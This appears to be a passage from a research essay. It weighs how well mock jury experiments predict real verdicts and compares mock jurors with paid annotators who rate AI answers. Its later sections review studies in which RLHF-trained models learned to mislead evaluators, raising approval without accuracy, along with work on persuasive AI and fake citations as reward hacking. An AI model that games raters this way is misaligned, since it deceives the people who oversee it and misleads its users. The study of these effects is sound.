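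Random differences also account for much of social psychology's poor record, because about two-thirds of its laboratory effects were small. Given the mix of effect sizes, such differences would produce about 16 reversals in social psychology, where Mitchell found 21, and nine or ten in industrial and organisational psychology, where he found two. Industrial and organisational psychology therefore seems to do better than its effect sizes would predict.

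A later review, Coppock and Green's (2015) *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, also covered economics and political science. It started with about 80 articles and kept 12 pairs of randomised experiments that researchers had explicitly compared. These yielded 21 pairs of effects, with a rank correlation of 0.73. One of the 12 comparisons had measured many outcomes, and including all of them instead of one lowered the correlation to 0.56.

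They also warn that selective publication could inflate such figures. In an invented example, they list eight pairs of experiments whose laboratory and field effects correlate at only 0.14. Leaving two of the pairs unreported raises the correlation to 0.76. Meta-analyses have a related weakness, since they include only effects that many studies have tested, and researchers tend to abandon effects that do not work. A new finding about experts from a single experiment has not gone through this selection.

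### Why a high correlation does not fix the size of an effect

A correlation across many effects measures whether effects that are large in the laboratory also tend to be large in the field. The correlation would be 1 even if every effect were exactly half as large in the field as in the laboratory.

In Mitchell's data, the mean laboratory and field effects were both 0.17, so laboratory studies did not overstate effects on average. Individual pairs often disagreed, though, typically by about as much as the average effect (standard deviation 0.18). Some of that spread is sampling error, because each average comes from a limited number of studies, so the true effects probably differ by less.

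Anderson and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.73 between laboratory and field effects, but the results differed for ingratiation, a topic close to research on likeable experts. Ingratiation means flattering people or otherwise trying to win their favour. It improved people's evaluations of the person doing it by 0.38 standard deviations in university studies, but made them very slightly worse (−0.07) in the field.

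How closely laboratory and field results need to agree depends on the decision. Mitchell points out that even a weak correlation may justify further research, while a strong one may not justify an expensive programme. A lawyer deciding whether to pay for a distinguished expert needs to know the size of one effect in one kind of trial.

### Jury research at different levels of realism

No published meta-analysis compares laboratory and field estimates of how much an expert's credentials, fee or manner persuades jurors, and none could yet, because nobody has a sound field estimate. Some jury research does compare more and less realistic studies of other effects.

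Only one of Anderson and colleagues' 38 pairs concerned trials. In that pair, the link between jurors' authoritarian attitudes and their judgments of the defendant was 0.49 standard deviations in live trials and 0.30 in less realistic ones. But only three studies used live trials, and a finding about jurors' personalities may not apply to the effect of a witness.

A meta-analysis of Scottish verdicts allows a comparison of written and video mock trials. Scottish juries have been able to choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven", a second form of acquittal with the same legal effect. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* (Jackson, Curley and colleagues, 2024) combined ten mock trials with 1,778 jurors and found that offering the third verdict reduced the odds of conviction by about 40 per cent. When the vote counts listed in the paper are pooled by medium, the reduction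 is about 32 per cent in the six written trials and 44 per cent in the three on video, a difference well within chance. Longer and more realistic materials did not weaken this effect, though the video trials still had no real defendant, and all the votes came before any deliberation.

Researchers have tried hardest to connect the laboratory with events outside it in their work on pretrial publicity (PTP). Experiments generally find that people who read negative coverage of a defendant are more likely to convict. Judges have objected that the coverage in these experiments is artificial and that participants read it shortly before the trial. *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?* (Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, 2014) describes a study designed to answer these objections. The study followed the prosecution of New York police officers over the shooting of Sean Bell.

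The researchers recruited 130 people in New York, who had been exposed to the real coverage for 14 months, and 177 in Boston, where few people knew of the case. After dropouts, 115 remained in New York and 156 in Boston. The Boston participants read five or ten newspaper articles that favoured either the prosecution or the defence. Both groups then followed the testimony online, in six sessions over ten weeks. In New York, 72 per cent of those whose exposure had favoured the prosecution voted to convict on at least one count, compared with 41 per cent of those whose exposure had favoured the defence. In Boston, the figures were 63 and 40 per cent.

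Daftary-Kapur and Penrod conclude that natural and experimental publicity had the same influence, and that courts should therefore have more confidence in laboratory research on it. The two effects are similar, at about 32 percentage points for natural publicity and 23 for experimental publicity. But the margin of error on the difference is more than 20 points, so natural publicity could have had a much larger effect or a somewhat smaller one. The researchers also did not randomly assign the New Yorkers to their exposure. People who already distrusted the police may have sought out coverage that favoured the prosecution, which would make natural publicity look more powerful than it was.

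The participants in both cities were all mock jurors, so the study is evidence about how people come across publicity, not about whether real jurors respond to it as mock jurors do. A similar study of experts could show mock jurors either a real expert's testimony or a scripted version, but their verdicts would still have no real consequences.

### The British dispute over rape myths

Research with real jurors sometimes seems to contradict mock jury experiments outright. The clearest example is a British dispute over rape myths (false beliefs about rape, such as that a genuine victim always fights back).

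The experiments appear to show that jurors' belief in rape myths matters. A 2020 review by Fiona Leverick, on which the Scottish Government relied, found "overwhelming evidence" that jurors hold such beliefs. By Ross's count, 25 of the 28 quantitative studies it cites on willingness to convict found a significant link with belief in rape myths. Only two of the 28 included deliberation, and most did not re-enact a trial. Vanessa Munro and her collaborators produced better evidence by staging trials of about 75 minutes and recording the discussions that followed. In a later study for the Scottish Government, mock jurors who watched an hour-long video also raised rape myths, although other jurors very often challenged them.

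Cheryl Thomas of University College London reached the opposite conclusion after surveying 771 people in England and Wales as they finished jury service. She reported in 2020 that "hardly any" believed widespread myths about rape. She also argued that mock jurors are the wrong people to study, because they volunteer. In a survey of real jurors, 87 per cent said they would rather not have been called. Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths* quotes her as saying that volunteers "cannot be representative" of most people who serve, however well they match the population.

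In *Myths about Myths?*, Daly, Smith and colleagues object to both the survey and the conclusions people have drawn from it. Jurors could only agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and people who have just finished a public duty may want to sound fair-minded. Someone can also reject a myth in general but still use it in a particular case. In one study they cite, 168 people scored low on a questionnaire about rape myths and then made comments endorsing those myths in interviews.

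They also dispute the phrase "hardly any". Almost half of Thomas's jurors expected a complainant to be visibly distressed while giving evidence, and one in four agreed that it is hard to know whether it was really rape if both people were drunk. Thomas accepts that jurors need better guidance about distress. She argues that the question about drunkenness has no agreed correct answer, which is reasonable, since someone can think a case is hard to prove without believing a myth. But the answers about distress are hard to reconcile with her summary.

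Conviction statistics do not settle whether laboratory effects hold in real trials. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making* (Hudspith, Wager and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 2.6 per cent of rapes recorded in England and Wales in 2020 led to a conviction. According to figures from Thomas that Ross cites, juries that year convicted in 72 per cent of non-historic cases with an adult female complainant. The two figures are compatible because most reports never reach a jury. Even the second figure doesn't show how many of the acquittals were due to rape myths.

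Studies of real jurors also disagree with one another. Hudspith and colleagues cite other research with real jurors that found that misconceptions affected verdicts. They also cite an analysis of 394 stranger rape cases in which convictions were 50 per cent more likely when the attack happened outdoors, as the stereotype of a "real" rape would predict. However, there may also be better evidence of an outdoor attack, such as a witness or a camera recording.

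Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measured different things. Thomas measured how many jurors hold a belief, while the experiments mostly measured how verdicts differ between people who hold it and people who do not. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that jurors who believe a myth are 20 percentage points less likely to convict. The belief then lowers the average juror's chance of convicting by 8 points if 40 per cent of jurors hold it, but by only 1 point if 5 per cent do. The experimental results could therefore be accurate even if Thomas is right that few jurors hold such beliefs.

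Some countries have considered letting experts correct rape myths in court. Hudspith and colleagues reviewed eight studies of attempts to correct these beliefs in mock jurors, several of which used an expert witness, and found mixed results. In one series of experiments, mock jurors convicted more often when the expert also discussed a hypothetical case than when the expert gave only general facts. If such an expert persuades only people who believe a myth, the effect in court will depend on how many jurors believe it. A sample with twice the proportion of believers as a real jury would show twice the effect, even if believers in both groups responded identically.

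### What shadow juries could settle

Ross suggests using the shadow juries described earlier to resolve the dispute. These juries watch real trials and deliberate without affecting the outcome. Courts could recruit them from people summoned for jury duty but not chosen, which would answer Thomas's objection to volunteers if most of those invited agreed to take part. Researchers could record the deliberations and ask jurors for their views before and after.

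Researchers could test this better by combining the two sides' methods. They could ask shadow jurors Thomas's questions, then record them discussing a real rape trial. This would show whether people who reject a myth in a survey go on to use it when they deliberate. Showing some of the juries an educational message about rape myths, as Ross also proposes, would test whether correcting the beliefs changes votes.

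Disagreement between real and shadow juries is hard to interpret because two real juries would sometimes disagree about the same case. In an Oxford study of 30 trials in the 1970s, the real and shadow juries disagreed in a quarter of cases. Any two juries would disagree about that often if each had an 85 per cent chance of reaching the more likely verdict. Researchers should therefore seat at least two shadow juries at each trial and see whether they disagree with the real jury more often than with each other.

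Ross accepts that one or two shadow juries per trial give little statistical power. Some complainants would also refuse to testify in front of them, but he would ask for their consent and expects enough to agree. Shadow juries also take time, since the median Crown Court case has about 12 hours of hearings, though staging a trial that long with actors would cost more.

The Scottish Government did not wait for better evidence before proposing a pilot scheme, based partly on mock jury research, in which judges would decide serious sexual offence cases without juries. It dropped the plan in October 2024, according to the Centre for Male Psychology, a critic of research on rape myths.

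### Predicting an effect in a new setting

A published margin of error usually covers only the uncertainty about the average effect in settings like those already studied. To predict the effect in a new setting, researchers also have to allow for real differences between settings. If the estimated average effect has a standard error *SE*, and true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation *τ*, the 95 per cent range for a new setting is roughly

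estimate ± 1.96 × √(*SE*² + *τ*²)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experiments put the effect of an expert's doctorate on the log odds of conviction at 0.4, with a standard error of 0.1, and that *τ* is 0.3. The usual confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 0.6, entirely above zero. The range for a new setting is wider, about −0.2 to 1.0, because it replaces the standard error with the square root of 0.1² + 0.3², which is 0.32. If half of jurors would otherwise convict, the conviction rate with the doctorate could be anywhere from 45 to 73 per cent, and there is about a one-in-ten chance that the doctorate would reduce it.

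| Illustrative case | *SE* | *τ* | 95% range for a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.22 to 1.02 |
| Four times as many similar participants | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.20 to 1.00 |
| Unlimited similar participants | 0 | 0.30 | −0.19 to 0.99 |
| Researchers explain three-quarters of the variance between settings | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.75 |

Even an unlimited number of similar participants would narrow the predicted range for a new trial by only about 5 per cent, because more data of the same kind reduce *SE* but not *τ*, the variation between trials. Spreading participants over several cases, as described earlier, also helps by reducing the error in the average effect across cases, but a prediction for one new trial still includes the full variation between trials.

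The last row of the table is more promising. It is based on the assumption that the doctorate matters much more when testimony is complex, and that this accounts for three-quarters of the variance between settings. If researchers know this and can say which kind of trial they are predicting, the remaining *τ* falls by half. To find such patterns, they have to deliberately vary the testimony, the case and the participants, and test the interactions.

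Nobody knows *τ* for experts' credentials, but for the effect of a third verdict, a standard calculation from the vote counts of the ten trials in Jackson and colleagues gives an estimate of about 0.2 on the log odds scale. The third verdict reduced the odds of conviction by about 40 per cent on average, but in a new mock trial the reduction could be anywhere from about 4 to 63 per cent. With only ten trials, the estimate of *τ* is very uncertain.

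That range is for another mock trial, and a courtroom differs more from the settings already studied. The formula assumes that the new setting resembles a random draw from those kinds of setting. Real trials have consequences, live witnesses and longer proceedings, which nearly all of the experiments lack. If these features shift the effect in one direction, the whole range will be too high or too low, and comparing mock trials with each other will not reveal the error.

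## How closely does a mock juror resemble a paid annotator of AI outputs?

A rating project at an AI company is also a new setting, which jury researchers never set out to predict. To collect ratings, developers usually have a model write two or more answers to the same request and ask a person which is better. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes this as the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers typically use the choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Annotators therefore never see most of the answers that their ratings influence. To evaluate a finished model, developers can count how often raters prefer its answers to a rival model's or to a professional's work.

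### Who annotators are and what they earn

Some annotators come from the same websites as mock jurors. *PlaylistEval* (2026) used Mechanical Turk, and *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) used Prolific.

Larger projects hire through contractors and often set entry requirements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators comparing answers in science or mathematics needed a relevant degree, and those comparing code needed experience as software engineers. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models can do professional work, was stricter and used graders from the occupation whose work they were judging.

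Developers may also choose people who share their views. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how often they agreed with the researchers.

Hiring specialists does not guarantee that they will rate answers in their own field. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by a union of Google workers and a campaign group, surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them. One worker with a doctorate said that people with and without advanced degrees now did the same tasks. Google used to encourage raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024 it began telling them to rate the parts they understood. According to Android Authority, they also had to note their lack of knowledge, and Google responded to criticism by saying that raters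 do not review answers only for their content.

Annotators' pay varies widely. Workers in the union survey reported a median of $15 an hour, although the survey spread through social media and worker networks and may have attracted people with complaints. The Mechanical Turk workers in *PlaylistEval* averaged $8.23. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a commercial job board, listed a median advertised rate of $50 in December 2026. Mercor, a start-up that hires professionals to produce training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), or about $133 each. Advertised rates can overstate earnings, because annotators often wait for work. Two-thirds of the union's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for that time.

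### Time, rules and checks

Some ratings take a few minutes and others take longer than a typical mock jury experiment. Annotators took about seven minutes to compare two long answers in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), while graders in *GDPval* averaged over an hour per comparison.

Employers often set the pace. About 69 per cent of the union's respondents had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One respondent described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on something the length of an essay.

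Annotators' instructions can be far more detailed than a mock juror's. Wang and colleagues' annotators scored each answer on five scales, including correctness and clarity. They then compared the answers on a scale with "much better" at each end and briefly justified their choice. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use chatbots. They also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, which removes many of the cases in which an unqualified rater would most resemble a juror listening to an expert.

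AI researchers discard many of their annotators' ratings. In *PlaylistEval*, one item in ten was a question with an obvious answer, and anyone who failed one had all their ratings dropped. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, excluded 151 of 972 judgments. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which workers rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations, discarded and replaced about 43 per cent of its initial data. Online mock jury experiments have had losses on a similar scale.

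Even careful raters often disagree. Experts in *GDPval* agreed 71 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues report much better agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But they collected three to five ratings of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. Even if five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree. The 0.89 therefore describes the cleaned dataset and overstates how well the annotators agreed.

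People also disagree with themselves. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their ratings after three days, they preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If each person has a lasting preference and every rating has the same chance of matching it, that chance would be 80 per cent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A cue that changed 10 per cent of lasting preferences in one direction would then shift the ratings by only 6 percentage points. Errors like these mostly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of ratings, but a bias towards confident answers that many annotators share would not.

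Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that the errors are random. They argue that people often have no real view on what they are rating and form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority judgment about harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure.

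### Specialists and AI raters

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the rating humans still do. Chalkidis examined the public documents for six families of models and found little about how developers select and train annotators. He also describes a growing reliance on AI-generated feedback. Anthropic, however, says in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it hires workers through data work platforms to choose between answers and test the models' safety.

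Part of the work has shifted from choosing answers to writing rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer should meet. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks without a checkable answer. A Chinese feature article, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer on a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria, spending hours on each task. A model's confident wording cannot sway someone who sets the criteria before seeing the answer, but it might still sway whoever applies them.

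AI models can take over some of the judging. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts in *GDPval* 66 per cent of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI labelling under human guidance matched a set of human-verified labels better than either people or AI did alone. But AI raters do not always judge as people do. The three annotators in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* considered about 20 per cent of facts about a user relevant to a request, while AI judges considered 40 to 60 per cent relevant. Mock jury experiments provide no direct evidence of how AI raters respond to persuasion, but they could still matter indirectly, because developers often train AI raters on human choices or check them against those choices.

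### Jurors, mock jurors and annotators compared

The table describes the most common arrangement for each role. The mock juror takes part in an online experiment, and the annotator compares answers for a living or for extra income.

| | Real juror | Online mock juror | Annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Citizens whom a court has summoned and lawyers have questioned | Paid volunteers who meet the basic requirements for jury service | Paid workers in many countries, from crowdworkers to professionals |
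| Medium | Live witnesses, often over days | A short written case, sometimes a video | Mostly text on a screen, sometimes with files or images |
| Deliberation | Yes, towards a joint verdict | Rarely | Rarely; developers combine separate ratings |
| Stakes | Someone else's liberty or money | None beyond a fee for taking part | Their own pay and future work; distant effects on a model's users |
| Question asked | Has this side proved its case? | The same, plus ratings of the expert | Which answer is better, and by how much? |
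| Repetition | One trial | One case | Dozens to thousands of items |
| Feedback | None on whether the verdict was right | None | Quality checks and rejections, often without reasons |

### Courtroom objections that lose force

In several respects, the mock juror is closer to the annotator than to the real juror. Reading a transcript is a poor substitute for watching a witness, but an annotator who compares two chatbot answers is also reading text. Annotators usually decide alone, so researchers have less need to estimate how deliberation would change the result. Like mock jurors, they don't decide a defendant's fate. Judge Posner complained that Zeisel's study was a written exam on an imaginary case, which is also a fair description of many annotation tasks.

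The objection that researchers measure the wrong outcome is even weaker for annotators. Ratings of an expert are weak evidence about verdicts, but an annotator's job is to rate the answer itself. In Study 3 by Gittings and colleagues, a clear explanation satisfied people more than a rambling one did, but verdicts did not change significantly. A lawyer could reasonably ignore the difference in satisfaction, but a developer who trains a model on people's ratings could not, because the model would learn from differences of that kind.

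This does not mean that every cue in the jury literature threatens training. Cain and Smith tested a large difference in qualifications, and it barely changed even the expert's credibility rating. An effect also may not carry over to paid annotation just because the mock juror's task resembles it more closely.

Specialists resemble mock jurors much less than other annotators do. A *GDPval* grader knows the field, spends an hour on a comparison and writes a detailed justification. Under the two-route models, such a grader should rely on substance more than an online volunteer would. Mock jury findings are a better guide to people who rate quickly and outside their expertise. The union survey and Google's change of policy suggest that some annotators do work this way.

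An annotator whose choices displease a reviewer may also lose work, whereas a mock juror receives the same fee for either verdict. Nearly a third of the union's respondents said an employer had suspended them at some point, and only 14 per cent found the standards they had to meet completely clear. An annotator who believes that reviewers favour long, assured answers therefore has a reason to choose them even without finding them convincing, and no mock jury experiment on experts tests for this.

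### What annotators do that mock jurors do not

Mock jurors in most of these experiments see only one version of the expert, such as Dr. Jones or Mr. Jones but not both. Annotators see two answers side by side, which makes a difference in tone or length easy to notice. That difference can also decide their choice, because two answers to the same question may be alike in most other respects. In the invented short trial used earlier, an expert's doctorate raised support from 50 to 69 per cent. If annotators' views on everything else about the two answers varied only half as much as jurors' views on the rest of that case, a cue of the same strength would raise support from 50 to 84 per cent.

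Seeing both answers can protect annotators as well. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the annotator knows which claim to check. Among the experiments on credentials, the PCB trial is the closest parallel because it had opposing experts.

Courts forbid jurors to research the case, while Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to search the web. A search can settle a date or a drug's name in seconds, so a confident tone should matter less for simple facts. Searching helps less with a long argument, particularly under a five-minute limit. Mock jury experiments may therefore overstate how much manner influences annotators on questions they can look up, and be more accurate on other questions.

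No lawyer cross-examines an AI answer before an annotator rates it, but annotators who judge alone may lose little as a result. In the experiment by Salerno and colleagues, cross-examination did little to help participants tell the experts apart until they deliberated.

Mock jurors and annotators also see different cues. Annotators normally do not know which model wrote an answer, although Patwardhan and colleagues note that graders might have recognised models by their style, and that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A chatbot also has no credentials, fee or physical demeanour, so most research on these cues in experts has no close equivalent in annotation. The findings most likely to apply come from the small part of the literature on wording, such as whether an explanation is clear and whether a speaker claims to be "certain" or "reasonably certain".

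The effect of repetition is harder to assess. A mock juror usually judges one case. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators each compared pairs of chatbot replies at least 100 times, and the three annotators in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* each made 3,973 judgments of relevance. Experience could teach annotators that assured answers are often wrong, but only if someone tells them when they have made a mistake. Workers in the union survey described rejections without explanation. Without feedback, practice could just make annotators quicker to trust assured answers. An experiment in which each person reads one case cannot show how an expert's influence changes over many cases.

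### Training selects the messages that work

A researcher writes two or three scripts for an expert and measures how people respond. During training, an AI model keeps producing new outputs, and those that earn high ratings are reinforced. The effect can therefore be large after training even if the average effect in an experiment is small.

Suppose that an answer's style raises its rating by 0.1 standard deviations on average, and that this effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.2. These numbers are invented. An experimenter who picks one answer at random should expect an effect of 0.1. A developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the largest effect should expect

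0.1 + 0.2 × 2.51 ≈ 0.6

where 2.51 is the average maximum of 100 independent draws from a standard bell curve. The calculation assumes that the effects follow a bell curve, that the 100 draws are independent, and that the developer can measure each effect without error.

It also assumes that the developer selects for style alone, whereas annotators care about accuracy and usefulness too. The last column of the table assumes that substance affects an answer's rating independently of style, that it varies twice as much between answers as style does, and that the developer keeps the answer with the highest overall rating.

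| Answers to choose from | Average effect of the winner's style, selecting for style alone | Average effect of the winner's style, selecting for overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

Even when substance matters more than style, picking the highest-rated of 100 answers triples the influence of style. This shows that selecting good answers by their ratings also selects for persuasive style. It doesn't measure how far training misleads people, because the winning answer's substance is also much better than average.

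The independence assumption probably makes the estimate too high, because one model's answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. If half of the variation in the effect of style were shared by all 100 answers, selecting for style alone would give about 0.45 instead of 0.6. Real training also adjusts the model gradually rather than choosing from a fixed list, so 100 is only an illustration.

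*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a deliberate attempt to make a chatbot more persuasive by selecting among its replies. Researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations about politics to predict how much each reply would change someone's beliefs. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers found that this method could substantially increase persuasion. Most developers select for good ratings rather than changes in belief, so a typical training run would probably push less directly towards persuasion.

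Because training selects for highly rated outputs, the variation between scripts matters more than the average. If every confident script raised ratings by 0.1, training could gain no more than that from confidence, but if some raised ratings by 0.5 and others lowered them, training could find the ones that worked. Testing many scripts would therefore show how much training could exploit a cue, as well as helping to estimate an expert's average effect across cases. Experiments with one script per condition cannot measure this variation, however many people take part.

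## How much should courtroom findings count beside direct tests of AI raters?

Researchers can test directly whether persuasive AI answers mislead raters. They pick questions with known answers, show raters what a model wrote, and count how often the raters accept something false. Mock jury experiments can rarely do this, because most trials have no verdict that researchers know to be right. Salerno and colleagues came close to such a test by giving one expert a much stronger study than the other.

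### How often people accept a wrong answer

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people on Prolific. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. The other 354 tried to talk quiz takers into particular answers and earned money when they succeeded. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with one of these persuaders or with an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

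Quiz takers who worked alone got 70 per cent of the questions right. Accuracy was 82 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had a smaller effect in both directions (78 and 62 per cent). The 15-point fall with Claude reflects everything it wrote, including its arguments, so it does not show how much any one cue contributed.

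Few annotators work with a model that argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more typical mix of right and wrong answers. It gave 192 people on Prolific four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. They spent about seven minutes per question, including time to question the model, and earned £18.16 for the whole study.

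Participants' final answers were right 71 per cent of the time, significantly less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by accepting every initial answer. When the initial answer was wrong, only 72 of the 192 participants reached the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model's replies during the conversation had supported the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, but this had no significant effect on accuracy. The bonus was unusual because it depended on whether a model did better when it imitated the participant's questions. Liu and colleagues used a more natural incentive, paying for correct answers, and Claude still misled many people. However, they had no unpaid group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the money helped.

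Raters can also be too suspicious. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 Prolific workers looked for errors in short AI-written highlights of longer descriptions. Only 24 per cent passed the attention checks, and workers often marked too many errors.

Experts also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgments of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the errors that the researchers had planted, and objected to 10 per cent of the correct judgments. But they seldom changed their own ratings to match an error. When the AI judgment contained an error, they revised 21 per cent of their ratings. Only 17 per cent of those revisions, or fewer than 4 per cent of the ratings, were in the wrong direction. The experts had already formed their own views, which may have protected them.

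### Changing an opinion or raising a donation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations, most of them with an AI model or a human persuader. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI shifted their attitudes 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues and had spent about eight paid hours preparing.

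In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Neither outcome measures rating errors, because the policy questions had no correct answer and giving 21 pence to charity is not a mistake. A person can also find an argument moving and still rate it as inaccurate. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can change what people think and do, but they don't show how often an annotator will approve a false answer.

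Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in the conversations and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with these ratings (*r* = 0.05), so participants seem to have been largely unable to tell when the claims were false. However, they did not have to check the claims, and an annotator with a search engine might do better.

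The number of claims seems to matter more than their accuracy. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer beat coached debaters. Because the limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, the experiment does not show which of the three affected persuasion.

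Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline is good news for voters, but it doesn't help AI training because a developer records an annotator's rating straight away.

### Confident wording

Cramer and colleagues found that mock jurors trusted a steady expert much more than a nervous one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran a similar test on written AI answers. They instructed several models to summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides, either authoritatively or in a cautious and uncertain way. Prolific workers with perfect approval ratings saw two answers at a time and checked each for various kinds of error, while other workers rated overall quality. As a benchmark, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error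 themselves.

The workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher ratings for quality (*r* = 0.68), but this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, so the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Cramer and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness. The researchers who built the benchmark also knew what they expected to find. But Hosking and colleagues tested 1,500 answers from several models on three kinds of task, so their result is much less likely to depend on one particular phrase than a result from a single courtroom script.

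Later evidence on confident wording is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than human persuaders did. In their statistical model, these words accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage in getting people to choose the answer it argued for. But the AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested used fewer such words than people did and were more persuasive anyway.

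These two results concern why AI persuades better than people, not whether confident wording works. Neither team randomly assigned the wording. Hosking and colleagues did vary it, so their experiment remains better evidence that assertiveness affects ratings.

### Training on approval

If annotators miss errors in answers that sound right, training on their ratings could produce more such answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For the first, they hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork. Each saw a long passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of the answers, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the second task, ten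 computer science or electronics students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it. They earned up to $9 for a correct, fully confident decision.

RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' acceptance of its answers rose from 41 to 65 per cent in the reading task and by 18 percentage points in the programming task. With a second reward model, the reading-task figure rose from 47 to 70 per cent.

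Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's training code. It cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models did not receive the passages. Training could therefore teach the model to sound right, with little chance of making it more accurate.

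When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They tried this in only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests on people. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people working under time pressure, with money at stake, accepted many more wrong answers from a model whose training had rewarded plausibility. This is good evidence about evaluators but weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the experiment hid the reading passage from the reward model, which a competent developer would not do.

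But some real annotation does resemble the faulty setup. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the sources to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that preference collection usually skips this expensive step. An annotator who cannot check a citation is in much the same position as a reward model that cannot see the passage.

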